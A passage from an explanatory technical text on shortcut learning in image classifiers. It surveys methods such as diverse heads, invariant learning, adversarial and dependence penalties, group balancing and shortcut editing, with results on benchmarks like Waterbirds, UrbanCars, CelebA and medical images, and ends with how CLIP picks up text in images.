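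Edge detection removes most of the colour, so the Canny model could not easily learn the shortcut. Training on its predictions for the unlabelled images then led the BagNet to use other features. On the portraits, the Canny model also improved more than it did through self-training, which suggests that the BagNet had learned something useful besides hair colour. The gains were mostly on portraits where hair colour and gender conflicted.

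Self-training helped the standard network much less, because its own answers already relied on the shortcut. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020) found that self-training can reduce reliance on a shortcut if the original classifier is accurate enough. But on coloured digits with a 97% correlation between colour and label, self-training lowered accuracy from 72% to 67%.

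Unlike DivDis and D-BAT, co-training moves the models towards agreement. The developers choose between the features in advance by deciding what to remove from one model's input. This works only if the choice suits the shortcut. Edge detection would be a poor choice for HappyFaces because it preserves the letters' outlines. If the makers of the portrait classifier had wanted it to classify hair colour, edge detection would have removed the intended feature. Co-training also needs unlabelled images in which the shortcut no longer matches the label.

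Benoit and colleagues suggest applying the same idea to diversification by giving each classifier a different architecture and pretraining. ACE already includes a more general preference for boundaries that pass through regions with few examples, which discourages arbitrary labelings that give very similar images different labels. But it would not prevent the error with the glasses if people with and without glasses formed clearly separate clusters.

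## Can heads be kept apart without conflicting images?

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE all need unlabelled images that include some conflicting ones, which a developer may not have. Other methods separate the heads using each head's sensitivity to its inputs, exceptions in the source data, or artificial images.

### Penalising similar gradients

Teney and colleagues train many heads using only the source data. All heads receive the same features and learn the same labels, and a penalty discourages any two from responding to the same changes in those features.

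Write h for the features of a picture and gᵢ(h) for the score that head i gives to its predicted label. The gradient ∇gᵢ(h) lists how fast this score changes as each feature changes. To compare two heads, Teney and colleagues take the dot product of their gradients, which means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results:

δᵢⱼ(h) = ∇gᵢ(h) · ∇gⱼ(h)

total loss = Σ cross-entropy + λ × Σ δᵢⱼ(h)

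The last sum runs over all pairs of heads and all source pictures, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a picture has only two features: the word (1 for HAPPY, −1 for SAD) and the expression (1 for smiling, −1 for not smiling). The table shows three heads that fit the source labels equally well. A positive score means "happy".

| Head | Score | Gradient | Dot product with the word head | Score for a smiling face marked HAPPY | Score for a smiling face marked SAD |
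|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 4 × word | (4, 0) | 16 | 4 | −4 |
| Mixed | 2 × word + 2 × expression | (2, 2) | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Expression | 4 × expression | (0, 4) | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The labels determine each head's score on the source pictures, but not how the score changes around them. For a picture with features h close to a source picture with features h₀,

gᵢ(h) ≈ gᵢ(h₀) + (h − h₀) · ∇gᵢ(h₀)

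The first term is about the same for every head because they all fit the label. If the gradients differ, so does the second term, and the heads' predictions move apart as images become less like the source data. Heads can therefore learn to disagree on conflicting images without training on any.

Unlike the DivDis loss, this penalty uses only source pictures, so a head can't reduce it by detecting that a picture comes from the target data. But the approximation is reliable only near the source pictures, and a conflicting image may be far from all of them. Heads with different gradients may also use what a person would consider the same feature. For example, one head might respond to the first letter of the word and another to the last.

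### Results on four-part images

Ordinary networks had learned only the digit in Teney and colleagues' four-part images, but heads trained with the gradient penalty learned to use all four parts. The table gives the accuracy of the best head for each part.

| Part of the picture | Only this part informative in training | 8 heads | 32 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.7% | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
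| House number | 89.7% | 82.1% | 81.8% | 84.7% |
| Clothing | 77.4% | 59.6% | 69.2% | 71.7% |
| Vehicle | 68.7% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 61.7% |

Each head typically did well on only one part. With 96 heads, the best score on each of the three harder parts was within seven points of what the network could achieve by learning from that part alone. DivDis reached only 53.4% on the vehicles, even with unlabelled conflicting images, but it had just four heads.

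These scores depend on someone picking the right head for each part. Teney and colleagues' method also doesn't guarantee that any of the heads will be suitable. With too few heads, one may mix the intended feature with a shortcut, while with too many, the intended feature may be split among several. Training 96 heads takes little compute because each is a small network, and all the experiments ran on a single laptop.

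The four-part images suit this method because each part has its own region. The heads work directly on the pixels, so comparing their gradients amounts to comparing which regions they use. A colour and a shape that share the same pixels would be harder to separate this way. When the heads take their input from a ResNet backbone, the network has already averaged its features over all positions, so the penalty can't compare regions.

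Teney and colleagues tested that arrangement on photographs of six activities whose settings differ between training and testing, such as climbing on rock and climbing on ice. The best of 64 heads improved from 64.9% to 67.1%. Two older penalties that don't compare heads reached 67.0%, so keeping the heads apart added little to the best score.

### Do fixed features still contain the intended one?

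On Waterbirds-CC, Lee and colleagues found no benefit from the gradient penalty. Its worst-group accuracy was 33.4%, about the same as an ordinary ensemble's and far below DivDis's. They used their own implementation with only two heads, so the result is weak evidence of how well a large set of heads would do.

One possible reason for such a failure is that a fixed backbone may already have discarded the intended feature.

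Two experiments in *Peel, Don't Whack* show how much this depends on pretraining. In the first, a network learned from scratch to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four added shortcuts, such as a coloured border, each of which matched the label 95% of the time. Retraining only the last layer on edited pictures that broke these correlations gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network. In the second experiment, which used bird photographs and a backbone pretrained on ImageNet, the corresponding scores were 95.7% and 98.2%.

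A backbone trained only on the source data can therefore lack the intended feature almost entirely, while a pretrained one may keep it. Lee and colleagues describe the penalty as acting on pretrained features, so a missing bird feature is probably not the main reason for the 33.4%. The two heads may have relied on different properties of the background.

### Disagreement on hard source images

Scalable Ensemble Diversification (SED), by Rubinstein and colleagues, replaces the unlabelled images with difficult source images. It applies D-BAT's agreement loss to every source image, multiplied by a weight:

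weight of image n = Lₙ / L̄²

Lₙ is the cross-entropy loss of the classifiers' combined prediction for that image, and L̄ is the average of this loss over the batch. An image with a loss of 4 has a weight of 1 when the average is 2, and 16 when the average falls to 0.5. Disagreement therefore matters little until the classifiers have learned most of the labels, and then matters most on the images they still get wrong. To save computation, SED compares only one random pair of classifiers per batch.

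Difficult images can plausibly substitute for conflicting ones when the shortcut has exceptions, since a waterbird on land is difficult for a classifier that relies on the background. But under complete correlation, no source image contradicts the shortcut, so making heads disagree on the hardest faces in HappyFaces would not lead a head to use the expression. Rubinstein and colleagues' tests on ImageNet don't cover this case or establish exactly when the method should help.

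SED produced disagreement where D-BAT and DivDis had produced almost none. Five SED classifiers gave five different answers to each slightly corrupted ImageNet picture. But they also gave five different answers to each ordinary picture, and classified only 1.0% of ordinary pictures correctly. A milder version of SED had 82.9% accuracy on ordinary pictures and gave an average of 1.36 different answers per picture. On photographs of plants and animals outside ImageNet's classes, it gave an average of 4.68 different answers, which makes it useful for detecting unfamiliar images.

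SED also improved classification when Rubinstein and colleagues combined its classifiers' predictions. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, five combined classifiers reached 48.7%, compared with 44.7% for a single model. SED's best individual classifier was only about as good as the best one from ordinary ensembles.

### Sorting source images into environments

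Invariant learning uses exceptions more directly. It assumes that the source data come from several environments, such as different hospitals, and looks for one classifier that is optimal in all of them. A classifier that relies on a shortcut fails this requirement if the shortcut's relationship to the label changes between environments. Usually, nobody has recorded which environment each image belongs to. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2023) proposes EDNIL, which infers the environments with a multi-head network.

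Each head learns the rule that links the shortcut to the label in one environment. An image most likely belongs to the environment whose head predicts its label best:

P(e | x, y) = exp(−ℓ(fₑ(x), y)/τ) / Σ exp(−ℓ(fₖ(x), y)/τ)

Here fₑ is the head for environment e, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, and the sum runs over all heads k. The constant τ controls how sharply the method separates the environments.

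Suppose one head predicts the emotion written on the image and the other predicts the opposite, both with 90% confidence, and τ is 1. A smiling face labelled "happy" then has a 90% probability of belonging to the first environment if it is marked HAPPY, and to the second if it is marked SAD. This separates images whose word matches the label from those whose word conflicts with it. DivDis is designed to avoid a head that reverses the shortcut, but in EDNIL such a head is useful because it identifies the conflicting images.

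A separate network then learns to classify the sorted images, with a penalty if a simple adjustment would improve its predictions in any one environment. Relying on the word helps in the first environment and hurts in the second, so the penalty pushes the network to use the expression instead. This network is the final classifier, and the heads are used only during training. Two further losses prevent EDNIL from sorting images by label alone or by stable features that the classifier has already learned.

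The sorting can work only if some source images break the correlation. One of the conditions that Huang and colleagues adopt for useful environments is

H(Y | V) − H(Y | V, E) > 0

H(Y | V) is the uncertainty about the label Y once the shortcut V is known, and H(Y | V, E) is the uncertainty once the environment E is known as well. If the word matches 90% of the labels, H(Y | V) is 0.33 nats. Sorting the images perfectly into matching and conflicting ones reduces H(Y | V, E) to zero, so the condition holds. Under complete correlation, the word determines the label, so H(Y | V) is zero. H(Y | V, E) can't be negative, so no way of sorting the images satisfies the condition.

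Huang and colleagues tested EDNIL on coloured digits, where the task was to tell digits below five from the rest. They flipped 20% of the labels at random, so even a perfect digit classifier would score 80%. In the training images, the colour matched the label 85% of the time. On test images where the colour matched the label only 10% of the time, standard training scored 21.7%. EDNIL scored 75.2%, the same as an invariant learning method that had the ideal environments.

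The gain on Waterbirds was smaller. Accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 72.8% with standard training to 78.6% with EDNIL, compared with 83.2% for the method with ideal environments. Huang and colleagues had also added the validation images to the training set, which gave EDNIL more exceptions to learn from than usual because each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds in those images.

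### Generating new combinations

If the source data contain no exceptions, an image generator might create some. Diffusion models produce a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) trained such models on images in which all the features were completely correlated. The models still generated some new combinations, such as a heart in a colour that no heart had in the training drawings.

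It is important to stop training the generator at the right time. Early on, it produces many new combinations, but the pictures are poor. Later the pictures improve and new combinations become rarer, until the generator mostly reproduces the combinations it was trained on. Scimeca and colleagues measured this on simple drawings using a classifier trained on every combination. A developer who doesn't know what the shortcut is would not have such a classifier. They also explored using the diversity of the resulting classifiers to decide when to stop.

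They then trained ensembles of 100 networks to disagree on 3,000 generated images, using five disagreement losses, including one adapted from DivDis. The table gives the share of networks that still relied mainly on the shortcut, with the range over the five losses.

| Images and shortcut | No disagreement loss | Generated images | Real images with new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings, colour | 100% | 89–96% | 84–99% |
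| UTKFace portraits, ethnicity | 100% | 77–98% | 62–94% |
| CelebA portraits, pale skin | 100% | 91–100% | 86–100% |

Scimeca and colleagues conclude that the generated images are enough to remove dependence on the shortcut. Their results support a weaker claim, since most networks still used the shortcut. A few exceptions could be enough if someone can identify a good one. However, a network counted as an exception if it scored higher on another cue than on the shortcut, even if its accuracy on that cue was low. On the drawings, accuracy on data like the source data also fell, from 100% to between 76% and 92%.

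Real images with new combinations were only somewhat more effective than generated ones, so the quality of the generated images was only part of the problem. Averaging over all 4,950 pairs of networks may also have weakened the loss, as Benoit and colleagues suspected it did for DivDis with 64 heads.

### UrbanCars and the problem of several shortcuts

A developer who knows which features are shortcuts can create conflicting images by editing the source images. But removing one shortcut can increase the errors caused by another. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to measure this effect. Each picture shows a car, a background and another object, and the task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Urban cars usually appear in places like alleys, next to objects like fire hydrants, while country cars usually appear in places like forest roads, next to objects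 like cows.

The background and the object each independently match the car 95% of the time. Both therefore conflict with the car in only 0.25% of the training images, or about 20 of the 8,000 that Li and colleagues created. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy on conflicting images falls below average accuracy on data like the source data.

| Training method | Only the background conflicts | Only the object conflicts | Both conflict |
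|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO with background labels | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO with object labels | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO with both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

When Group DRO had labels for only one shortcut, it reduced the drop in accuracy caused by that shortcut but more than doubled the drop caused by the other. Methods that infer the shortcut from a network's early mistakes had a similar problem, because the network learned the two shortcuts at different speeds. After one pass through the data, its predictions matched the background 83% of the time and the object 61% of the time. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. JTT, one of these methods, reduced the background drop but increased the object drop when it used the network from the first pass, and did the reverse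 when it used the network from the second.

*Peel, Don't Whack* explains the effect with a linear model in which each cue adds to or subtracts from the score for the correct label. Suppose the car contributes 1.5, the background 1 and the object 2. If only the object conflicts with the label, the total is 1.5 + 1 − 2 = 0.5, and the answer is correct. Without the background, the total falls to 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the answer is wrong. The network has lost a cue that helped outweigh the object, but it relies on the object no more than before. A larger drop on one group is therefore weak evidence that the network has switched to the other shortcut.

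In this model, removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can lower accuracy on other groups. The same pattern appeared in the bird photographs, which had two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Breaking the correlation with the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on images where only the watermark conflicted fell from 97.3% to 93.5%.

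### One head for each known change

Li and colleagues designed Last Layer Ensemble (LLE) to suppress several known shortcuts at once. Users must know what the shortcuts are and how to alter them, but they don't need shortcut labels for individual images. For UrbanCars, Li and colleagues swapped backgrounds and objects between urban and country cars, which created labelled conflicting images. LLE trains one head on each type of altered image and another on the unaltered ones. A selector learns to identify which alteration an image resembles, and its output determines each head's weight.

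Separate heads help because one alteration can interfere with another. For example, repainting photographs in an artistic style makes texture less useful but can make a watermark more prominent. Li and colleagues also prevent the selector's training from changing the backbone, which might otherwise learn to extract more information about the shortcuts.

Among the methods that didn't use shortcut labels, LLE had the smallest drop in accuracy on UrbanCars images where both shortcuts conflicted. One method that used labels for both shortcuts had no drop on those images, but its average accuracy was 89.0%, compared with 96.7% for LLE.

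On ImageNet, adding a watermark to the test images lowered accuracy by 25.4 points with standard training and 6.2 points with LLE. When Li and colleagues removed the selector and averaged the heads equally, accuracy fell by 17.8 points. It fell by only 6.7 points with a single head trained on all the altered images, so most of the protection against watermarks came from those images. Separate heads helped more with changes in texture, where accuracy fell by about 61 points with LLE and 67 with a single head.

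Unlike DivDis, LLE doesn't use its heads as rival interpretations of the labels. Its developers choose the intended feature when they decide what to alter, so nobody has to choose a head afterwards. But they can alter only the shortcuts they know about. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that tests for known shortcuts can't confirm that a model uses meaningful features, since it may rely instead on a shortcut nobody has identified.

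### Finding and editing shortcuts automatically

*Peel, Don't Whack* tries to automate both the discovery of shortcuts and the editing, although it trains a single classifier instead of several heads. Its method, MD-PEEL, works as follows:

1. Compare images that a trained network finds difficult with images that it classifies confidently.
2. Use a model that handles images and text to describe how their contexts differ, for example in their backgrounds.
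3. Edit images to add or remove each suspected shortcut, and check that the edit has preserved the intended feature.
4. Keep the edits that noticeably change the network's output, and retrain on the edited images.

MD-PEEL reached 94.1% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars when it used exact tools to swap backgrounds and objects, compared with 20.0% for standard training. It reached 72.0% when an image generator made the edits. Across the image sets tested, only 14–43% of the accepted edits changed the background to the other type. On CelebA, the generated edits did not help; worst-group accuracy was 42.8%, compared with 44.8% for standard training.

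An edit can also damage the intended feature while keeping the old label. On the bird photographs, with correction only for the background, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edits had this fault.

The first step of MD-PEEL also works best when the shortcut sometimes fails in the source data, as it does in UrbanCars. On HappyFaces, a network that reads the word would make almost no mistakes on source images, and the few difficult images would have no conflicting word for the comparison to reveal.

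## What can be done when the shortcut is known in advance?

The words on the HappyFaces source pictures are plainly visible, so the makers of a classifier could record whether HAPPY or SAD appears on each picture. With these shortcut labels, they can train a single classifier to ignore the word, instead of training competing classifiers and choosing between them afterwards.

### A head that is meant to fail

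One method attaches two heads to a shared backbone, one to predict the label and the other to predict the shortcut. Training changes the backbone so that the label head succeeds and the shortcut head fails. If no head can recover the shortcut from the backbone's features, the label head can't use it either, because it receives the same features. *Learning Not to Learn* (2018) uses this layout for coloured digits, with one head for the digit and another for its colour.

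The second head has to be good at its task, because a badly trained head would fail even if the features still contained the word. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, dealt with this through gradient reversal, which trains the head and the backbone in opposite directions. (Their second head predicted whether a picture came from the source or the target data, because they wanted features with the same distribution in both.) For the faces, one training step would work as follows:

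1. The backbone turns a picture into features, and both heads make a prediction from them.
2. Each prediction has its own cross-entropy loss, one for the label and one for the word.
3. The weights of each head change in the direction that lowers that head's loss, so the word head keeps getting better at finding the word.
4. The gradients of both losses pass back towards the backbone. A gradient reversal layer, placed between the backbone and the word head, multiplies the gradient of the word loss by −λ.
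5. The backbone's weights change by

−η × (gradient of the label loss − λ × gradient of the word loss)

Here η is the step size and λ sets the strength of the reversal. The layer has no weights and passes the features to the head unchanged (*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, 2015).

Suppose increasing one backbone weight lowers the label loss at a rate of 0.3 and the word loss at a rate of 0.5, perhaps because the weight helps detect letters. Ordinary training on both losses would increase the weight. With λ = 1, the bracket is −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, so the weight decreases. With λ = 0.5, the bracket is −0.3 + 0.25 = −0.05, so the weight still increases slightly.

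When the two words are equally common, the lowest loss for a head with no information about which one is present is 0.69. A word head whose loss stays at that level has failed to predict the word, but a more flexible head might still predict it from the same features.

### Penalties on dependence

Other methods divide the features into two parts. The label head reads the first part, z₁, and the shortcut head reads the second, z₂. Both heads try to succeed, and a penalty D discourages the two parts from sharing information:

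total loss = label loss + shortcut loss + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

DivDis measures dependence between predictions, while these penalties measure it between features. They differ in the kinds of dependence they can miss.

| Penalty | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Whether two features rise and fall together on average | Any dependence that is not linear |
| Distance correlation | Whether pictures that are far apart in z₁ are also far apart in z₂ | Nothing with unlimited data, but small batches give noisy estimates |
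| HSIC (Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion) | The same comparison, with a similarity score (a kernel) in place of distance | Dependence that the chosen kernel barely registers; a linear kernel detects only covariance |
| Estimated mutual information | How well a network can tell real pairs (z₁, z₂) from shuffled ones | Whatever that network fails to learn |

A small example shows the weakness of covariance. Suppose a third of the faces say HAPPY, a third say SAD and a third have no text. Feature u is 1 for HAPPY, −1 for SAD and 0 for no text. Feature v is 1 if there is any text and 0 if there is none. The average of u is 0, and so is the average of u × v:

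(1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 + 0 × 0) / 3 = 0

The covariance is therefore zero, although v always equals u². The other measures are all above zero, which shows the dependence. The distance correlation is 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the mutual information is 0.64 nats. HSIC, which has no fixed scale, is 0.014 with a Gaussian kernel of width 1.

The usual estimator of mutual information between features is MINE, short for mutual information neural estimator. It trains a network T to give high scores to pairs from the same picture and low scores to pairs from different pictures:

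I(z₁; z₂) ≥ average of T over real pairs − ln (average of eᵀ over shuffled pairs)

The right-hand side is only a lower bound, so an estimate near zero can mean either that the parts are independent or that T is too weak to detect their dependence.

### When the word always matches the label

All these methods have a problem under complete correlation. Write S for the shortcut, Y for the label and Z for the features. If S and Y have the same value on every source picture, the features contain exactly as much information about one as about the other:

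I(Z; S) = I(Z; Y)

Removing all information about the word therefore removes the information about the label too. In gradient reversal, both heads now have the same task. If they also have the same weights, their losses have the same gradient, so with λ = 1 the two terms in the backbone's update cancel and the backbone learns nothing.

Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, prove a more general limit:

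I(Z; Y) ≤ I(Z; S) + H(Y | S)

H(Y | S) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the shortcut is known. The limit holds because the information Z carries about the label can't exceed the information it carries about the label and the shortcut together, which is I(Z; S) + I(Z; Y | S). I(Z; Y | S) can't exceed H(Y | S), because no feature can remove more uncertainty than there is.

The limit also matters when the correlation is incomplete. Suppose both labels are equally common and the word matches the label in 95% of images. H(Y | S) is then 0.20 nats, while a perfect classifier needs 0.69 nats of information about the label. Even an ideal expression feature carries 0.49 nats about the word, because most smiling faces appear with the word HAPPY. A penalty that requires full independence on such data therefore pushes the network away from the correct features.

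Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues tested six shortcut-removal methods on CelebA portraits in which the label, blond hair, was completely correlated with the shortcut, sex. On portraits that broke this correlation, standard training was 33.9% accurate, and the six methods ranged from 29.1% to 33.9%. On census records, where the task was to predict income and sex was again the shortcut, neither standard training nor any of the methods exceeded 1.5%.

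The proof doesn't rule out a classifier that uses the expression, since that rule still fits every source label.

### Which extra data help

Developers still need a set of pictures in which the word and the expression vary separately, with labels for the word but not the expression. They could make these by printing randomly chosen words on unlabelled portraits, so that they already know the word in each picture. They could then train the label head on the source pictures and the word head only on the extra ones, where the features can contain the expression without revealing the word.

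*SABAF* (Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2023) tests a picture-editing filter on this kind of data. The filter compresses each portrait into a code that contains as little information as possible about the person's sex, then rebuilds the portrait from that code and a neutral value for sex. An ordinary classifier then trains on the rebuilt source pictures.

Without extra data, the filter gave 32.2% accuracy on conflicting CelebA portraits, slightly less than standard training. Adding portraits labelled only by sex raised accuracy to 47.2% when the added portraits were real and 48.1% when they were generated. Both figures are below 50%, so the classifier's answers still followed sex more often than hair colour on the conflicting portraits. On the census records, extra data raised the filter's accuracy on conflicting cases from 0.6% to 57.6%.

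### Training against a biased model

Some shortcuts are easy to describe but hard to label. Nobody can list every texture in a photo collection, for instance, but a network restricted to small patches has to rely mostly on texture. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2019) proposes ReBias, which trains such a restricted network alongside the main one and penalises statistical dependence between their outputs, as measured by the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For HappyFaces, the restricted network could be given only the strip of the picture that contains the word.

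*RC2020 Report* (2021), a reproduction of this work, sets out the two updates for each batch:

- The main network changes to lower its cross-entropy loss plus λ × HSIC.
- The biased network changes to lower its own cross-entropy loss minus a multiple of HSIC.

The second update moves the biased network towards the main one, so the main network has to become independent of the biased network closest to it, not just of a fixed one.

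In a test on artificial points with three labels, ReBias raised accuracy from 55% to 89%, even though the shortcut matched every source label. This is consistent with the limit above because the shortcut was a coordinate that could vary among points with the same label. The main network could ignore that variation while keeping the information that the label reveals. A shortcut with only two values, such as HAPPY and SAD, varies less within each label, though differences in font or position might add some variation.

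*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) contrasts ReBias, which relies on statistical independence, with methods that give training examples different weights. Learning from Failure is a method of the second kind. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train two networks of the same design and exaggerate the first one's preference for easy cues. Its loss is

(1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability that it gives to the correct label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.5, a picture on which the network is already 90% right has a factor of 0.95, and one on which it is 10% right has a factor of 0.32. The first network therefore concentrates on the pictures that the easy cue explains.

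The second network gives each picture the weight

biased network's loss / (biased network's loss + second network's loss)

Suppose the second network still gives "happy" and "sad" a 50% chance each, so its loss is 0.69. If the biased network gives a smiling face marked SAD only a 1% chance of being "happy", that picture has a weight of 0.87. If it gives a smiling face marked HAPPY a 99% chance of being "happy", that picture has a weight of 0.01.

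Nam and colleagues tested Learning from Failure on coloured digits, using test images in which colour and digit were unrelated. When colour matched the label in 95% of training images, accuracy rose from 77.6% with standard training to 85.4%. When it matched in 99.5%, accuracy rose from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO reached only 84.5% and 59.7%, even though it used colour labels and Learning from Failure did not. Learning from Failure still needs some training images in which the shortcut fails. It was one of the six methods that Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues tested on completely correlated portraits, where it scored 30.5%, below standard training.

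Nam and colleagues also found that some correlations do no harm. When they reversed the task, making colour the label and the digit the shortcut, accuracy stayed at 99.97%. A developer who notices a correlation should therefore test whether the network relies on it before trying to remove it.

### Balancing the groups

Shortcut labels also allow much simpler methods, as long as the source data contain some conflicting pictures. With balanced sampling, the network sees every combination of label and shortcut equally often, usually because pictures from the rare groups are repeated. Group DRO gives extra weight to the group on which the network does worst, and last-layer retraining refits only the output layer on balanced data. Balanced sampling and Group DRO are still standard baselines in recent work such as *ProME* (2026).

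*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compares three ways of balancing the groups: discarding pictures from the common groups, repeating pictures from the rare ones, and giving pictures from the rare ones more weight. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the choice greatly affected worst-group accuracy but barely changed average accuracy.

### Altered digits, X-rays and retinal scans

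*Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (Müller, Fay and colleagues, 2024) compared balancing with the more elaborate methods on two tasks. The first was telling the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with stroke thickness as the shortcut. The second was detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) repeated the comparison with more methods and added retinal scans, with an artificial image filter as the shortcut.

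In both studies, the shortcut matched the label in 95% of the training images. The table gives the 2026 results on test images, only 5% of which had a shortcut that matched the label. Scores are AUC in per cent, so 50 is chance. The fifth column shows how often a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the features meant for the lung diagnosis. The ideal is 50%.

| Method | Digits | X-rays | Retinal scans | Sex recovered from X-ray features | Training time on X-rays |
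|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads, no penalty | 88 | 46 | 74 | 85% | 6 min |
| Balancing | 97 | 84 | 90 | 67% | 2 min |
| Gradient reversal | 96 | 64 | 93 | 69% | 19 min |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 49 | 88 | 76% | 14 min |
| Distance correlation and balancing | 98 | 85 | 98 | 54% | 3 min |
| Estimated mutual information | 98 | 85 | 97 | 52% | 52 min |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 91 | 49 | 82 | 82% | 5 min |

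On the digits and X-rays, balancing alone came within one point of the best methods, and on the X-rays it was the fastest of the leading ones. But on the retinal scans, adding distance correlation raised the score from 90 to 98. Balancing also did less well on X-rays in the 2024 study, scoring 79.8 against 87.7 for estimated mutual information. Müller and colleagues still called balancing "surprisingly effective".

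Balancing left more information about the shortcut in the features than the best penalties did. The current label head can ignore this information, but a head that someone later retrains on data where the shortcut correlates with the label could start using it. On the X-rays, gradient reversal left about as much of this information as balancing did, which confirms that making one shortcut head fail doesn't remove the shortcut from the features.

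Distance correlation did little for the X-rays by itself but worked well with balancing. The limit above may explain why. On the original training data, even ideal features for the two tasks share 0.49 nats of information, so the penalty discourages the correct solution. Balancing removes this conflict by making the two labels independent. However, estimated mutual information worked well without balancing, so the conflict does not always prevent success.

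Maximum mean discrepancy has a more basic flaw as a penalty, because it compares the overall distributions of z₁ and z₂ and ignores which values occur in the same picture. Two copies of the same feature therefore have a discrepancy of zero, even though each determines the other. When Müller and Berens combined this penalty with balancing, a classifier could recover stroke thickness from the digit features 98% of the time.

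How much all these methods help depends on how strongly the shortcut correlates with the label. On the digits, none gave a substantial gain when the shortcut matched 85% or less of the training labels. At 98%, the best raised the AUC by 25 to 30 points.

### Erasing or randomising the text

If the shortcut is overlaid text, developers can also erase it from the pictures, but the edit itself may reveal which word was there. A blank patch fitted to HAPPY, for example, would be wider than one fitted to SAD. The patch should therefore have the same size and position in every picture, and developers must erase text from the target pictures too.

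The alternative is to replace the word in each picture with a random one and keep the expression label. This works even when the word and label are completely correlated, because it creates the missing combinations. Every picture needs a random word, because if only half of them get one, the word still matches the label in 75% of the training data.

*Peel, Don't Whack* compares such edits with methods that use group labels. One of its datasets contains bird photographs with two shortcuts. The background matches the label 95% of the time, and a semi-transparent copyright watermark matches it 90% of the time. The table gives worst-group accuracy for this dataset and four others.

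| Image set | Standard training | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining | Randomising the known shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with background and watermark | 66.5% | 85.6% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 86.3% | 92.2% | 94.0% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 80.5% | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | 87.6% | 89.9% | no exact edit available |
| Spawrious, one-to-one version | 55.1% | 80.1% | 71.9% | no exact edit available |

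Randomising the shortcut worked best wherever developers could edit it exactly, but on Waterbirds it beat last-layer retraining by less than two points. The advantage can also disappear if developers miss a shortcut. On the bird images with two shortcuts, randomising only the watermark gave 85.8%, about the same as Group DRO. The group-label methods are the stronger choice for hair colour and gender, which developers can't edit by simply pasting over part of the image.

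The group-label methods did much worse on the cat and dog pictures with four added shortcuts. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 34.4% and last-layer retraining 43.6%, compared with 70.9% for randomising all four shortcuts. If each shortcut fails independently 5% of the time, all four conflict with the label in about six pictures per million, so a training set of 8,000 would usually contain no pictures from this rarest group to reweight.

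Settings are also hard to choose when few pictures contradict the shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compares five correction methods on small datasets whose validation pictures have the same strong correlation as the training pictures. Tuning was unreliable because so few validation pictures contradicted the shortcut. The most consistent of the five methods adds edited pictures to the training data, but Bender, a co-author of the study, had helped develop it.

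Shortcut labels may also be scarce. An automatic tool that groups pictures by the evidence a network uses had difficulty with complex features and very small groups. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024) point out in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation* that even methods that train without shortcut labels often need them in the validation data to choose a model.

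## What changes when a model takes both images and text?

A vision-language model takes an image and some text, and either scores how well they match or writes an answer. This makes two shortcuts possible. The model can rely on words inside the picture instead of the object, as when it labels a smiling face marked SAD as "sad". It can also answer from the text input alone, and still score well if most questions that begin "Is the person smiling" have the answer "yes".

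### Why training on captions teaches a model to read

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a caption. Training makes each image more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. The probability that image i belongs with caption j is

P(j | i) = exp(s × cᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(s × cᵢₖ)

Here c is the similarity between an image and a caption, s is a scale of about 100, and the sum runs over all captions k in the batch. Reading text in the image lowers the loss because captions often repeat that text. For example, the name on a shop front can distinguish the image's caption from many others about shops.

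To classify a picture, the user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of an apple", and chooses the caption most similar to the picture. A word written in the picture moves the picture's numbers towards captions that contain that word. A small shift can change the result because the model multiplies similarities by 100 before converting them to probabilities. If the similarity is 0.25 for "apple" and 0.29 for "iPod", the scores differ by 100 × 0.04 = 4, and "iPod" gets a probability of 98%.

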